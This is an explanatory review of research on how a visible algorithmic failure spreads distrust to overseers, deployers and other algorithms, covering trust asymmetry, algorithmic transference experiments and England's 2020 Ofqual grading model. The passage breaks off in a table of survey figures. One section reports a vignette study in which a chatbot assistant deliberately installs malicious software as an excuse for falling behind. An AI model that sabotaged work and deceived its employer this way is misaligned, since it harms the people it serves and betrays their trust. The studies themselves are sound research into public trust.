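# How a visible AI failure affects trust in the institutions that oversee it

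## What does it mean for trust to shift from a product to its overseers?

An institution can lose public trust over a failure it did not commit. If a regulator approves a product that later harms people, the public may think less of the regulator as well as the product, or even instead of it. This is a spillover, in which the failure of one body or product changes trust in another. Researchers have looked for spillovers after nuclear accidents, food scares and medical scandals, and more recently after failures of governments' own algorithms. Artificial intelligence makes the subject newly important because governments and companies ask regulators, auditors and outside evaluators to vouch for systems that the public cannot examine.

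Suppose a welfare agency buys software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. The software wrongly flags thousands of honest families, the agency stops their payments, and a newspaper reports it. Readers may trust that software less, and other scoring software too, since people tend to generalise from one failed algorithm to others (researchers call this algorithmic transference). They may blame the company that made the software, or the agency, which is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system on people. They may also blame the data-protection authority that allowed the software. The authority is an overseer, a body that approves, inspects, audits or regulates a system it did not make. Some readers may lose trust in experts in general. A deployer sometimes acts as the overseer too, which makes it hard to tell which of its two roles led the public to lose trust in it.

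Trust in an AI product and trust in its overseers can fall separately. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes the trustworthiness of the algorithm, the people who operate it and the institutions that regulate it. Survey answers support this distinction. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey that asked Americans separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI technology. People with more trust in government tended to favour regulating AI, while people with more trust in the companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. A single question about "trust in AI" would have hidden this difference.

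Saying that trust "shifts" from a product to its overseer means that the overseer loses more trust than the product does. Testing this requires measuring trust in both, ideally in the same people. There is some reason to expect such a shift, since a failure can be evidence that the overseer was careless, as Bayesian accounts of blame suggest. But it remains a hypothesis, and a fall in trust in a regulator does not confirm it if trust in the product fell further.

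### Trust, reliance and reputation

Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Organisational researchers have used this definition since the 1990s, and the paper applies it to regulators. People make themselves vulnerable in this way when they deposit money in a bank or board a plane. Their willingness to do so rests on three beliefs about the other party: that it can do the job (competence), that it cares about their interests (benevolence), and that it keeps to acceptable principles, including honesty (integrity). Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, review research on public attitudes to risk and arrive at nearly the same three under other names: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty.

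In the welfare example, the data-protection authority might have missed the flaw because its staff could not read the code. It might have known of the flaw and put the software company's interests first, or it might have lied about what it knew. Each case would give the newspaper's readers a different reason for distrust, and a person can doubt an institution's integrity while still believing in its ability. People may doubt a regulator's benevolence most, even before anything goes wrong. *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023) reports a nine-country survey of people who work in or with regulatory systems, such as officials, regulated firms and interest groups. Respondents rated regulators lower on benevolence than on ability or integrity in finance, food safety and data protection alike.

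Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier, an influential writer on the subject, held that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. Some philosophers disagree and treat trust as only a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. On Baier's view, the benefit claimant only relied on the software, but she trusted the people who chose it and the people who checked it. This is one reason to expect people to resent the institutions around a machine rather than the machine itself, although survey respondents seem to have little difficulty answering questions about trusting AI.

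The same entry describes trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. Someone may trust a medicines regulator to test for side effects but not to resist political pressure. A general question about whether people trust the regulator combines these judgements, so a scandal that destroys one of them may hardly change the answer.

Scholars of public administration use the related idea of reputation more often than trust. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define it as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. An agency has a reputation among many groups at once, while trust belongs to a particular person who has something at stake. A scientist may think highly of an agency's laboratories and still decline to take a drug on the agency's assurance. In a book on the US Environmental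 Protection Agency, Robinson, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz argue that an individual agency can acquire a reputation that differs from people's view of government as a whole, so damage to one overseer may not appear in surveys about "the government".

### Why the public depends on overseers

Few passengers can inspect a jet engine, and few benefit claimants could understand the code that scores their claims. Aleksovska and colleagues point out that aeroplanes, lifts and food only work as products if people are willing to trust them with their lives. Overseers supply part of that confidence. According to Maggetti and colleagues, citizens rely on regulators to judge the quality and risks of what they buy, so citizens who think a regulator is incompetent are also less able to judge the firms it regulates.

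An overseer usually covers many products. If its approval of one turns out to have meant little, people have less reason to rely on its approval of the others, even though those products have not changed. Distrust can therefore spread from a failed product to the overseer, and then to products that work well. This happens only if people relied on the approval in the first place. Someone who had never heard of the data-protection authority has no reason to think worse of other software when the authority is disgraced.

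Experimental evidence suggests that greater trust in a regulator can increase trust in a company it oversees. Maman (2022), in *Do Regulators' Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?*, asked 1,984 people about an invented financial app that required full access to their personal financial data, and varied the democratic qualities of the agency regulating it. Of the four qualities tested, only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the company. Combining all four also raised it indirectly, by increasing trust in the regulator. The result does not establish whether a discredited regulator reduces trust in the company.

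Psychologists have disagreed about why people rely on authorities. An influential study from 2000, with 90 students and 25 hazards, found that trust in authorities was related to people's views of a risk only when they felt they knew little about it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks, and their results contradicted the original. Further analyses, which they had not registered in advance, suggested that people instead depend on powerful institutions when they have too little control over a threat themselves. If this tentative explanation holds, publishing more technical detail would do little to reduce the public's dependence on overseers, because a claimant who cannot refuse the welfare agency's software remains dependent however well she understands it.

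Overseers have trust to lose. In a survey of 5,765 citizens in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway, Maggetti and colleagues found that average trust in regulators was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in every country. They speculate that the public sees regulators as more independent and expert than politicians.

### The asymmetry principle

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that trust usually grows slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it at once. This asymmetry principle is the best-known claim about how trust changes. The evidence came from a questionnaire in which Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 short statements about a nuclear power plant, some good news and some bad, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. For example, one statement was that the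 plant kept good records, and another was that an investigation had found its records poor.

Slovic reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White reanalyzed the data using all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07, though individual statements varied a good deal. Falsified records did the most damage, followed by employees drunk on the job. The most effective piece of good news was a local board with the authority to close the plant, and an on-site government inspector also ranked high. Slovic's study, which established how fragile trust is, therefore also found that people respond strongly to oversight, particularly when the overseer has real power.

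Part of Slovic's explanation is that bad events tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good events are hard to single out. For example, nobody can count the good events in a day of safe operation. This problem is especially acute for overseers, because much of their success consists of accidents that didn't happen.

A weakness of the original test is that it asked about nuclear power, which many people already disliked. Bad news may have affected their trust more than good news only because it agreed with what they thought. Mathew White and Richard Eiser designed an experiment to check this. They wrote twelve events, six good and six bad, and told participants that these had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again changed trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did,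 but good news had the larger effect on trust in the pharmaceutical industry.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events in line with those views, but among people in the middle, bad news had a greater effect than good news. This matters for new technologies because many people have yet to make up their minds about them.

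The kind of good news also matters. In a second study of nuclear managers by White and Eiser, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a good standing policy raised trust by 1.69 points, while a single good event raised it by 0.83. Bad events lowered trust by 1.55 points, about as much as a good policy raised it.

Recent work has found the asymmetry outside the nuclear industry. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read one of two news stories or none. In one story, a street seller changed the frying oil every day; in the other, a restaurant manager had left the same oil in use for a long time. Everyone then answered a question about whether most people in society can be trusted. Although the bad story was about a single manager, it lowered trust in people generally by 0.43 standard deviations, while the good story raised it by 0.23. The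 participants were young and mostly university-educated, so the exact figures may not carry over to the Chinese population as a whole.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can survey the public with the same questions before and after a failure. These surveys measure how trust changed in real conditions, including the news coverage and argument that followed, and can show whether a fall lasted. The most informative ones return to the same people. Eiser and White describe how Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, then wrote to the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away, but people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. Without the first survey, the researchers would have had to ask people what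 they used to think, and people might not have remembered accurately. Van der Meer (2026) designed a study to compare remembered with recorded political trust. One hypothesis was that people who have since lost income overestimate how much they used to trust.

In a vignette experiment, people read an invented or edited story and then answer questions about it. Aleksovska and colleagues, for instance, presented 1,568 Danes with media allegations that a regulator had been too lax or too strict, and varied how the regulator responded. Because participants are randomly assigned a version, differences in their answers must come from differences in the stories. But the experiments are less realistic than following a real failure. Participants usually read one short text and answer within minutes, with no rival account from the opposition or the firm, and they have nothing at stake in the attitudes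 they report. Slovic's questionnaire was even less realistic, since it asked people to predict how their own trust would change.

Behaviour comes closest to the definition of trust, because a parent who has a child vaccinated has accepted the vulnerability. Vaccination rates and the number of eligible people who apply for a benefit also show what people do when something is at stake. But these figures are hard to interpret. Vaccination may fall because clinics have closed, and benefit claims may fall because the rules have changed. Behaviour can also hide distrust, since someone who needs a benefit will apply to an agency she no longer trusts. Maggetti and colleagues observe that where people cannot opt out of a regulatory system, distrust appears as watchfulness instead.

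The main risk is misreading the surveys, because a change in trust around a scandal also reflects other events in the same months, such as an election, a recession or an epidemic, and may only continue an earlier trend. Eiser and White note that trust in public institutions fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s before levelling out. A scandal in the middle of that period would have seemed to cause a decline that was happening anyway.

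Asking the same people twice does not solve this, since they lived through the same election. A better check is to compare the overseer with a similar body that had no part in the failure. If trust in both fell equally, the failure may not be the cause. But this comparison assumes that the failure did not affect trust in the second body. If it lowered trust in both about equally, the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

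## Do people generalise from one failed algorithm to other systems and agencies?

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) named people's tendency to generalise from one failed algorithm to others, and tested it on failures of government algorithms. They ran 13 preregistered vignette experiments with 3,724 participants. Typically, some participants read that an algorithm had made serious mistakes, and others read that a person had made the same mistakes. Participants then judged how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to fail at similar work.

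Psychologists already had evidence of algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm err give up on it faster than they would on a human adviser. Algorithmic transference is distrust of other algorithms that played no part in the mistake. The claim is that a failed algorithm makes people doubt other algorithms more than a failed official makes them doubt other officials.

### From Arkansas to Kentucky

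One of the experiments adapted a news report about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an algorithm used by the state cut her hours to 32 without explanation. Some of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the rest read that a person had. All of them then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

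The gap was almost the same size among 300 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, who read about wrong social security payments in Britain. It was also much the same among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing, who read about a Michigan system that had falsely accused a family of unemployment fraud. Technical knowledge does not seem to reduce transference. In a later experiment with 502 participants, those who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed as much transference as those who did badly.

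Even the participants who read about a human error expected the next official to make mistakes. Their score of 4.84 was well above the middle of the scale. People had a low opinion of benefit calculations in general, and the algorithm's error lowered it by about half a point.

### Why algorithms seem alike

Social psychologists have long known that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as one of these other groups. In the experiment with 502 participants, they told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong, so that both conditions started from the same figure. Participants rated algorithms that do this work as much more similar to each other (5.60 out of 7) than people who do it (4.46). This perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 points of a 0.67-point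 gap in expected errors. The researchers also measured whether participants excused a human mistake as a bad day but saw an algorithm's mistake as part of its nature, and found that this explained almost none of the gap.

A further experiment, with 403 people, tried to change the belief directly by telling some participants that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Among those who had read about a failed algorithm, this lowered the expected chance of another failure from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not reliably different from the figure for a person. The equivalent statement about human officials had no effect, presumably because people already believed it. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it may overstate how easily an agency could reassure the public. Participants had no reason to doubt what they read, whereas an agency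 has an obvious interest in persuading people that its own software is different.

The paper's subtitle describes people as overgeneralising, and the authors point out that US agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems probably differ. But the experiments do not show that participants were wrong to generalise. Nobody told them who had made Kentucky's algorithm, and two states that buy from the same supplier may well get systems with the same flaw. Whether transference is a mistake depends on how much the systems share, which the public can seldom find out.

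Some people hardly generalise from one failed algorithm to others. In a study of 400 participants, this transference appeared only among those who rated their discomfort with new technology above about 3.2 on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.4.

Later work has repeated the main result but explains it differently. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in different settings, and in all of them people generalised more widely from AI errors than from comparable human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks that no algorithm can learn will also see algorithms as alike in that respect. But they suggest different remedies. An agency could address the belief that algorithms are alike by stressing that its system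 has a different origin from the failed one, or the belief that AI cannot learn by showing that somebody has corrected the fault.

### When a person makes the final decision

People did not generalise from one failed algorithm to another when the second only assisted a person. In this experiment, 304 people read about wrong disability payments in Michigan and then rated the chance of error in a planned system in Ohio. When an algorithm had failed in Michigan and another would decide alone in Ohio, the rating was 5.39. When Ohio's algorithm would only make an initial calculation and a person would make the final decision, the rating was 4.30. This was about the same as when both states relied on people (4.60).

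Longoni and colleagues call this arrangement human oversight, but the human is an official who works for the deployer and decides each claim. An outside body that inspected the software might not reassure people in the same way. Michigan's failed algorithm had also worked alone, so participants could reasonably think that Ohio had fixed the problem. They might have been less forgiving if Michigan's algorithm had failed with an official checking its work.

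*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a technician worked with AI and either succeeded or failed. Failure lowered people's trust in the technician on all three measures but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI, or in the two as a team. The analysis did not test whether the loss of trust was reliably larger for the technician than for the AI. Still, having a person in the process may protect the reputation of algorithms, partly because people lose trust in that person instead.

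### Claiming benefits and trusting agencies

Few people can choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their claim, but they can decide not to make one. In three of the experiments, the researchers therefore asked participants how likely they would be to use a public service they needed if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to run it. The table gives their reluctance after reading about a failure elsewhere, from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely). The last column shows how much of the gap the researchers could statistically attribute to participants' expectation of further errors.

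| Service | Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Gap | Traced to expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Cash aid for poor families | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Algorithmic failures put people off applying for benefits more than human failures did, although on average participants still leaned towards applying for both kinds of benefit. But the errors participants expected explain only about a quarter of the gap in two of the experiments and 30 per cent in the third. Much of the rest may be dislike of having an algorithm decide one's claim, which participants could have felt before they read anything.

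The experiment on consumer complaints is the only one in which the institution that failed was a regulator. Participants read that an algorithm at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American banks and lenders, had mishandled most of the complaints it processed. They then became more reluctant to take a complaint to their own state's consumer agency if it also used an algorithm. So distrust can spread from one overseer to another, at least when the first one's own software has failed. The experiment doesn't show whether distrust would also spread after a regulator wrongly approved someone else's product.

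Only one of the experiments measured trust in an agency directly. Its 200 participants read that an algorithm (or a person) had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if the department employed an algorithm (or a person). Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithmic failure and 4.02 after the human one. This difference of more than a standard deviation is the largest effect in the series.

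This result is limited evidence about trust in oversight institutions. The Rhode Island police are a deployer, and nobody asked participants about a body that had approved or inspected the software. Participants were also asked how much they would trust the department if it used an algorithm, so someone who gave a low score may have objected to using an algorithm in child protection and might have trusted the same police force without one.

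The experiment also lacked a comparison group that had not read about a failure. To take hypothetical figures, if such a group had rated the department 3.00 when it used an algorithm and 4.50 when it used a person, then each failure would have lowered the rating by 0.48 points, and the entire gap of 1.50 would have existed beforehand. The real baseline is unknown, but there is reason to think it was lower for the algorithm. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 Americans read short news extracts about scientific advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. They trusted the advances less when AI was involved, although none of the extracts was chosen to report a failure. In the researchers' own analysis of the police experiment, expected errors accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.50 points, which is consistent with a lower baseline for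 the algorithm.

### Experiments with a baseline

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison between chatbots and humans. Its 720 participants read about a chatbot or human assistant at work who either deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software without incident. They then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally. Reading about the misconduct raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. One assistant's conduct clearly affected people's view of the rest, but the difference between chatbots and humans was not statistically significant.

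A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general or humans in general. The bad deed raised suspicion of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 but did not change opinions of humanity. This difference is partly to be expected, because participants know many humans and are human themselves. For a failed welfare algorithm, a more natural comparison is with other caseworkers. That is closer to the first experiment, where wrongdoing by either kind of assistant made participants think worse of its group.

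These results make it fairly certain that one AI's conduct affects opinions of other AIs. Most of the experiments also support the claim that this effect is stronger than the effect of a person's conduct on opinions of their colleagues, but this is less certain. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of deliberate sabotage, and people may generalise differently from a miscalculation. Nearly all of this research also relies on invented situations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes spillovers as a robust phenomenon, but notes that earlier studies typically involved distinct systems or hypothetical scenarios.

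A British experiment provides a baseline for trust in government itself. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people, each of whom read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, the text described the work of human officials, the benefits of using AI, or those benefits followed by one of three risks. The risks were that the state could no longer manage without the system, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, and that nobody could see how it reached them.

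Trust in government was 3.21 out of 7 when people read about human officials. Reading about the benefits of AI raised it to 3.71. When people read about the same benefits followed by a risk, trust was 0.45 to 0.55 points below the level for human officials, and about a point lower than with the benefits alone. Even reading only about the benefits raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50. Adding any of the risks raised it to about 5.4.

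The effect on trust was weakest in the welfare case, where only the warning that nobody could see how the system worked lowered trust significantly, by 0.40 points. The other two reductions, of 0.24 and 0.20, could have been due to chance. People who read about human welfare officials already had less trust in government (2.97) than those who read about tax or bail, so their trust had less room to fall.

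Wuttke and colleagues tested information about risks, which is not quite the same as news of a failure, although the warning about dependence did mention errors that the remaining staff could not explain. Some of the wording was strong, and one version ended by calling the tax office "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The experiment included no equally damning account of human officials, so the fall in trust may partly be a response to bad news of any kind. Participants were also answering questions about an imaginary country. The experiment does show that people's doubts about a system can extend to the government that chose it, and that praise for the system's efficiency does not prevent this.

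### Mistakes that no person would make

AI failures may damage trust more when the task is one people find easy. When a person gets something easy wrong, the mistake is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose a good mathematics student fails an easy problem 1 per cent of the time and a weak student fails it 20 per cent of the time. A wrong answer is then 20 times as likely from the weak student. If the good student fails a hard problem 50 per cent of the time and the weak student 80 per cent, a wrong answer is only 1.6 times as likely from the weak student. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people apply this reasoning to AI, and that it can mislead them because what is easy for a person is not always easy for a machine.

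Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. It solved 82 per cent of them, against 67 per cent for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Yet the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for humans. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

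The researchers then tested the idea on a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real failures, choosing pairs of answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some answers were understandable misreadings of the question and others were bizarre. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or a discussion of baby food, which is a bizarre one. The bizarre answers reduced trust by 75 per cent more than the understandable ones. Of the people who saw bizarre answers, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw understandable ones. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot (1.3 and 3.3 per cent, or roughly 6 people against 15).

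A later experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25, but the difference was not significant.

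Anthis and colleagues suggest that people do not mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. Their participants watched ten attempts and then saw a summary of how many had failed. Someone who reads about a welfare scandal usually learns only about the failures, not how many cases the system got right, and so must judge it mostly by how foolish the mistake seems. If that explains the different results, foolish mistakes will damage trust most where the public knows least about overall performance. Neither team asked about other systems, so it is still unknown how far a foolish mistake by one algorithm lowers trust in the rest.

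### Less outrage, wider doubt

Other research seems to contradict all this, finding that people are more forgiving of algorithms than of humans. According to Longoni and colleagues, Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that a brand loses less value in consumers' eyes when an algorithm caused the harm, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. However, Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong in which 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident.

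The contradiction disappears because outrage and transference are different judgements. Outrage is a judgement of whoever did the harm, and it depends on whether they could have known and chosen better. Transference is a guess about what something else will do. If a car's brakes fail because of a faulty part, the driver isn't angry at the part, but everyone with the same model has good reason to worry. If a careless mechanic caused the failure, people will be angry with that mechanic, but most will go on trusting their own mechanics.

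The experiment about Ezal found both reactions. After the sabotage, participants' belief that the assistant would behave well fell by 2.27 points if it was human and by 1.55 if it was an AI. Yet participants came to think worse of AIs in general, and not of humans in general.

The damage from a software failure can therefore spread even when the public is only mildly angry at the agency responsible. Other agencies that did nothing wrong may find that fewer people want to use their services. How far the damage spreads may depend largely on whether people attribute the failure to software or to an organisation. Longoni and colleagues gave 299 people the same story of wrong unemployment payments and attributed the errors to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21), and they assumed that people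 had made the brand's decisions. An agency in trouble thus has a reason to blame its software. Doing so may protect its own reputation, but it harms every other agency that uses an algorithm.

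## Did England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm damage trust in exams or in their regulator?

In August 2020, exam boards in England issued A-level grades calculated with a statistical model that the exam regulator, Ofqual, had designed. Ofqual withdrew the grades four days later, after a public outcry. Students take A levels at about 18, often to get into university, and GCSEs at about 16. Ofqual normally oversees the boards that set and mark these exams, but that year it was also responsible for the system that failed. If a visible failure makes people lose more trust in an overseer than in what it oversees, the effect should be easy to find here.

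### How the model worked

The government cancelled the summer's exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. For each subject, schools submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. The teachers' grades were generous, and according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair on students at the stricter ones.

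Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings more than their grades, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. For most classes, the model therefore did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at the school would get each grade, then assigned the grades in order of rank.

The prediction for an A level started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. The model adjusted these results if the new students had done better or worse in their GCSEs than the earlier ones. For each grade, the formula was:

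P = c + r(q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of this year's students who get that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's earlier students who did. The model also estimated the share expected nationally from students with the same GCSE results as this year's class (q) and as the earlier classes (p). The proportion of students with usable GCSE records is r, so a school with incomplete records got a smaller adjustment. Finally, the boards set national grade boundaries to keep results across the country close to a national prediction.

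Small classes were an exception, because no model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. Ofqual measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the total number in the earlier years. Teachers' grades stood if this size was below 5, had no weight if it was above 15, and were combined with the model's predictions in between. For example, a class of 6 with 18 earlier students had a size of 9, which gave the teachers' grades 60 per cent of the weight.

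Ofqual knew that this would favour subjects with few students. In a simulation with generous teachers, the share of A* grades in Classical Greek was 12.8 percentage points too high. Ofqual accepted some inflation because the alternative was to mark down students in larger classes to compensate.

### A strong student at a weak school

Suppose a school has entered 60 students for A-level history over three years, and none of them got an A*. This year's class has 20 students. Their GCSE results match those of earlier classes, except that this class has Amina, who is in the top tenth nationally, in place of a student in the middle. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*.

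| Grade | Earlier students (60) | Teachers' grades this year (20) | Model's grades this year (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 24 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 2 |

In the figures Ofqual used to illustrate the method, 36.1 per cent of students in the top tenth had got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent of those in the middle. Replacing a middling student with Amina therefore raises the expected share of A* grades in a class of 20 by about 1.8 percentage points. The school's earlier share was zero, so the prediction is 1.8 per cent. One student is 5 per cent of this class, and the model rounded to the nearest whole student, so the class gets no A* grades and Amina gets an A.

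Amina's GCSE results instead help the student ranked below her. They raise the predicted share of students with at least an A from 5 to 8.6 per cent, which is enough for that student to get a second A for the group. Only a change in the national grade boundary could still give Amina her A*. If she had been in a class of three at a school with nine earlier students, she would have kept her teachers' grade.

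The model lowers seven of the 20 grades in this class by one grade each. The real figures were similar. *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35.6 per cent of A-level results were one grade below the teachers' estimate and another 3.5 per cent were two or three grades below.

Many of the model's grades were probably wrong. *How bad were Ofqual's grades* (Duong, 2020) pointed out that when Ofqual tested the model on earlier exam results, it gave the wrong grade to about 35 per cent of biology students and 50 per cent of French students. Ofqual instead emphasised that, excluding the smallest classes, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It also argued that ordinary marking is uncertain too. However, the tests assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly, so the true error rate was probably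 higher.

### The reversal

People could evidently support the grading model's aim of consistent standards without accepting the grades it produced. When Ofqual consulted on the model's aims a few months before results day, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with them. Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Opinium's *The Political Report* (2020), based on a poll that day and the next, found that only 5 per cent of voters in England wanted the moderated results to stand.

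On 17 August, Ofqual announced that students would get their teachers' grades instead, or the model's grade if it was higher. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models and also went back to teachers' grades, so researchers have no unaffected UK exam regulator to compare with Ofqual.

Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told students that a "mutant algorithm" had affected their results. Tying grades to each school's past results was a deliberate choice, though the phrase suggests a malfunction. Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, and the Department for Education's most senior civil servant resigned.

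### Trust in exams afterwards

Ofqual pays the polling company YouGov to run a yearly survey on qualifications. Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) reports the answers of about 3,000 people surveyed in November and December 2020. About a third were from the general public, and the rest were teachers, head teachers, students, parents, employers and university staff. They answered the usual questions about qualifications in general, then new ones about 2020.

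In Ofqual's survey, 75 per cent agreed that GCSEs are trusted in general, much the same as the year before, but only 27 per cent agreed that they were trusted in 2020. Booth's *Trust in GCSEs plummets after exams fiasco, Ofqual survey reveals* led with the lower figure. For A levels, the figures were 82 per cent in general and 29 per cent for 2020. The share who thought GCSE marking was accurate rose from 39 to 46 per cent.

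The score for overall confidence in the qualifications, which combines answers to several questions, also rose. The increase came mainly from teachers, head teachers and universities, so it is weak evidence about the wider public. People who work in education may have come to value exams more after a summer without them.

Young people were less reassured. The share who agreed that A levels are trusted in general fell significantly in statistical terms, from 86 to 80 per cent. Only about 270 young people took part, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but they were more directly involved in the affair than most respondents.

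### Did people treat 2020 as an exception?

The obvious interpretation of these figures is that people condemned the grades from one unusual year but continued to trust the exams. If so, a failure can be highly visible without doing much lasting damage to the institution where it happens.

The survey's design makes this hard to confirm. YouGov reminded everyone of the 2020 arrangements, then asked them to answer the general questions without thinking of any particular year. People whose trust in GCSEs had fallen because of 2020 might reasonably have saved that complaint for the later questions, so the instruction may partly explain why the general figures held steady. YouGov could have checked this by giving half the respondents the old questions without the instruction.

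Ofqual's funding of the survey is a smaller worry. An independent company carried it out, and Ofqual published the unfavourable figures as well as the favourable ones. Earlier surveys in the series also had unfavourable results. Tes' *YouGov poll shows nearly half of teachers don’t trust GCSE and A-level*, written during an earlier period of exam reform, reports that Ofqual's own polling showed a marked decline in teachers' trust in the reliability of the system. The series can therefore detect a loss of confidence, at least among teachers.

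The next year's survey is a better test of how much the algorithm mattered. The government cancelled exams again in 2021, but this time teachers set the grades from students' work and no model adjusted them. Ofqual's *Perceptions Survey Wave 20* (2022) repeated the two sets of questions, with 2021 in place of 2020. The table shows the percentage who agreed that each qualification was trusted.

| Year | Source of grades | GCSEs in general | GCSEs that year | A levels in general | A levels that year |
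|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Algorithm, then teachers | 75 | 27 | 82 | 29 |
| 2021 | Teachers only | 73 | 32 | 83 | 32 |

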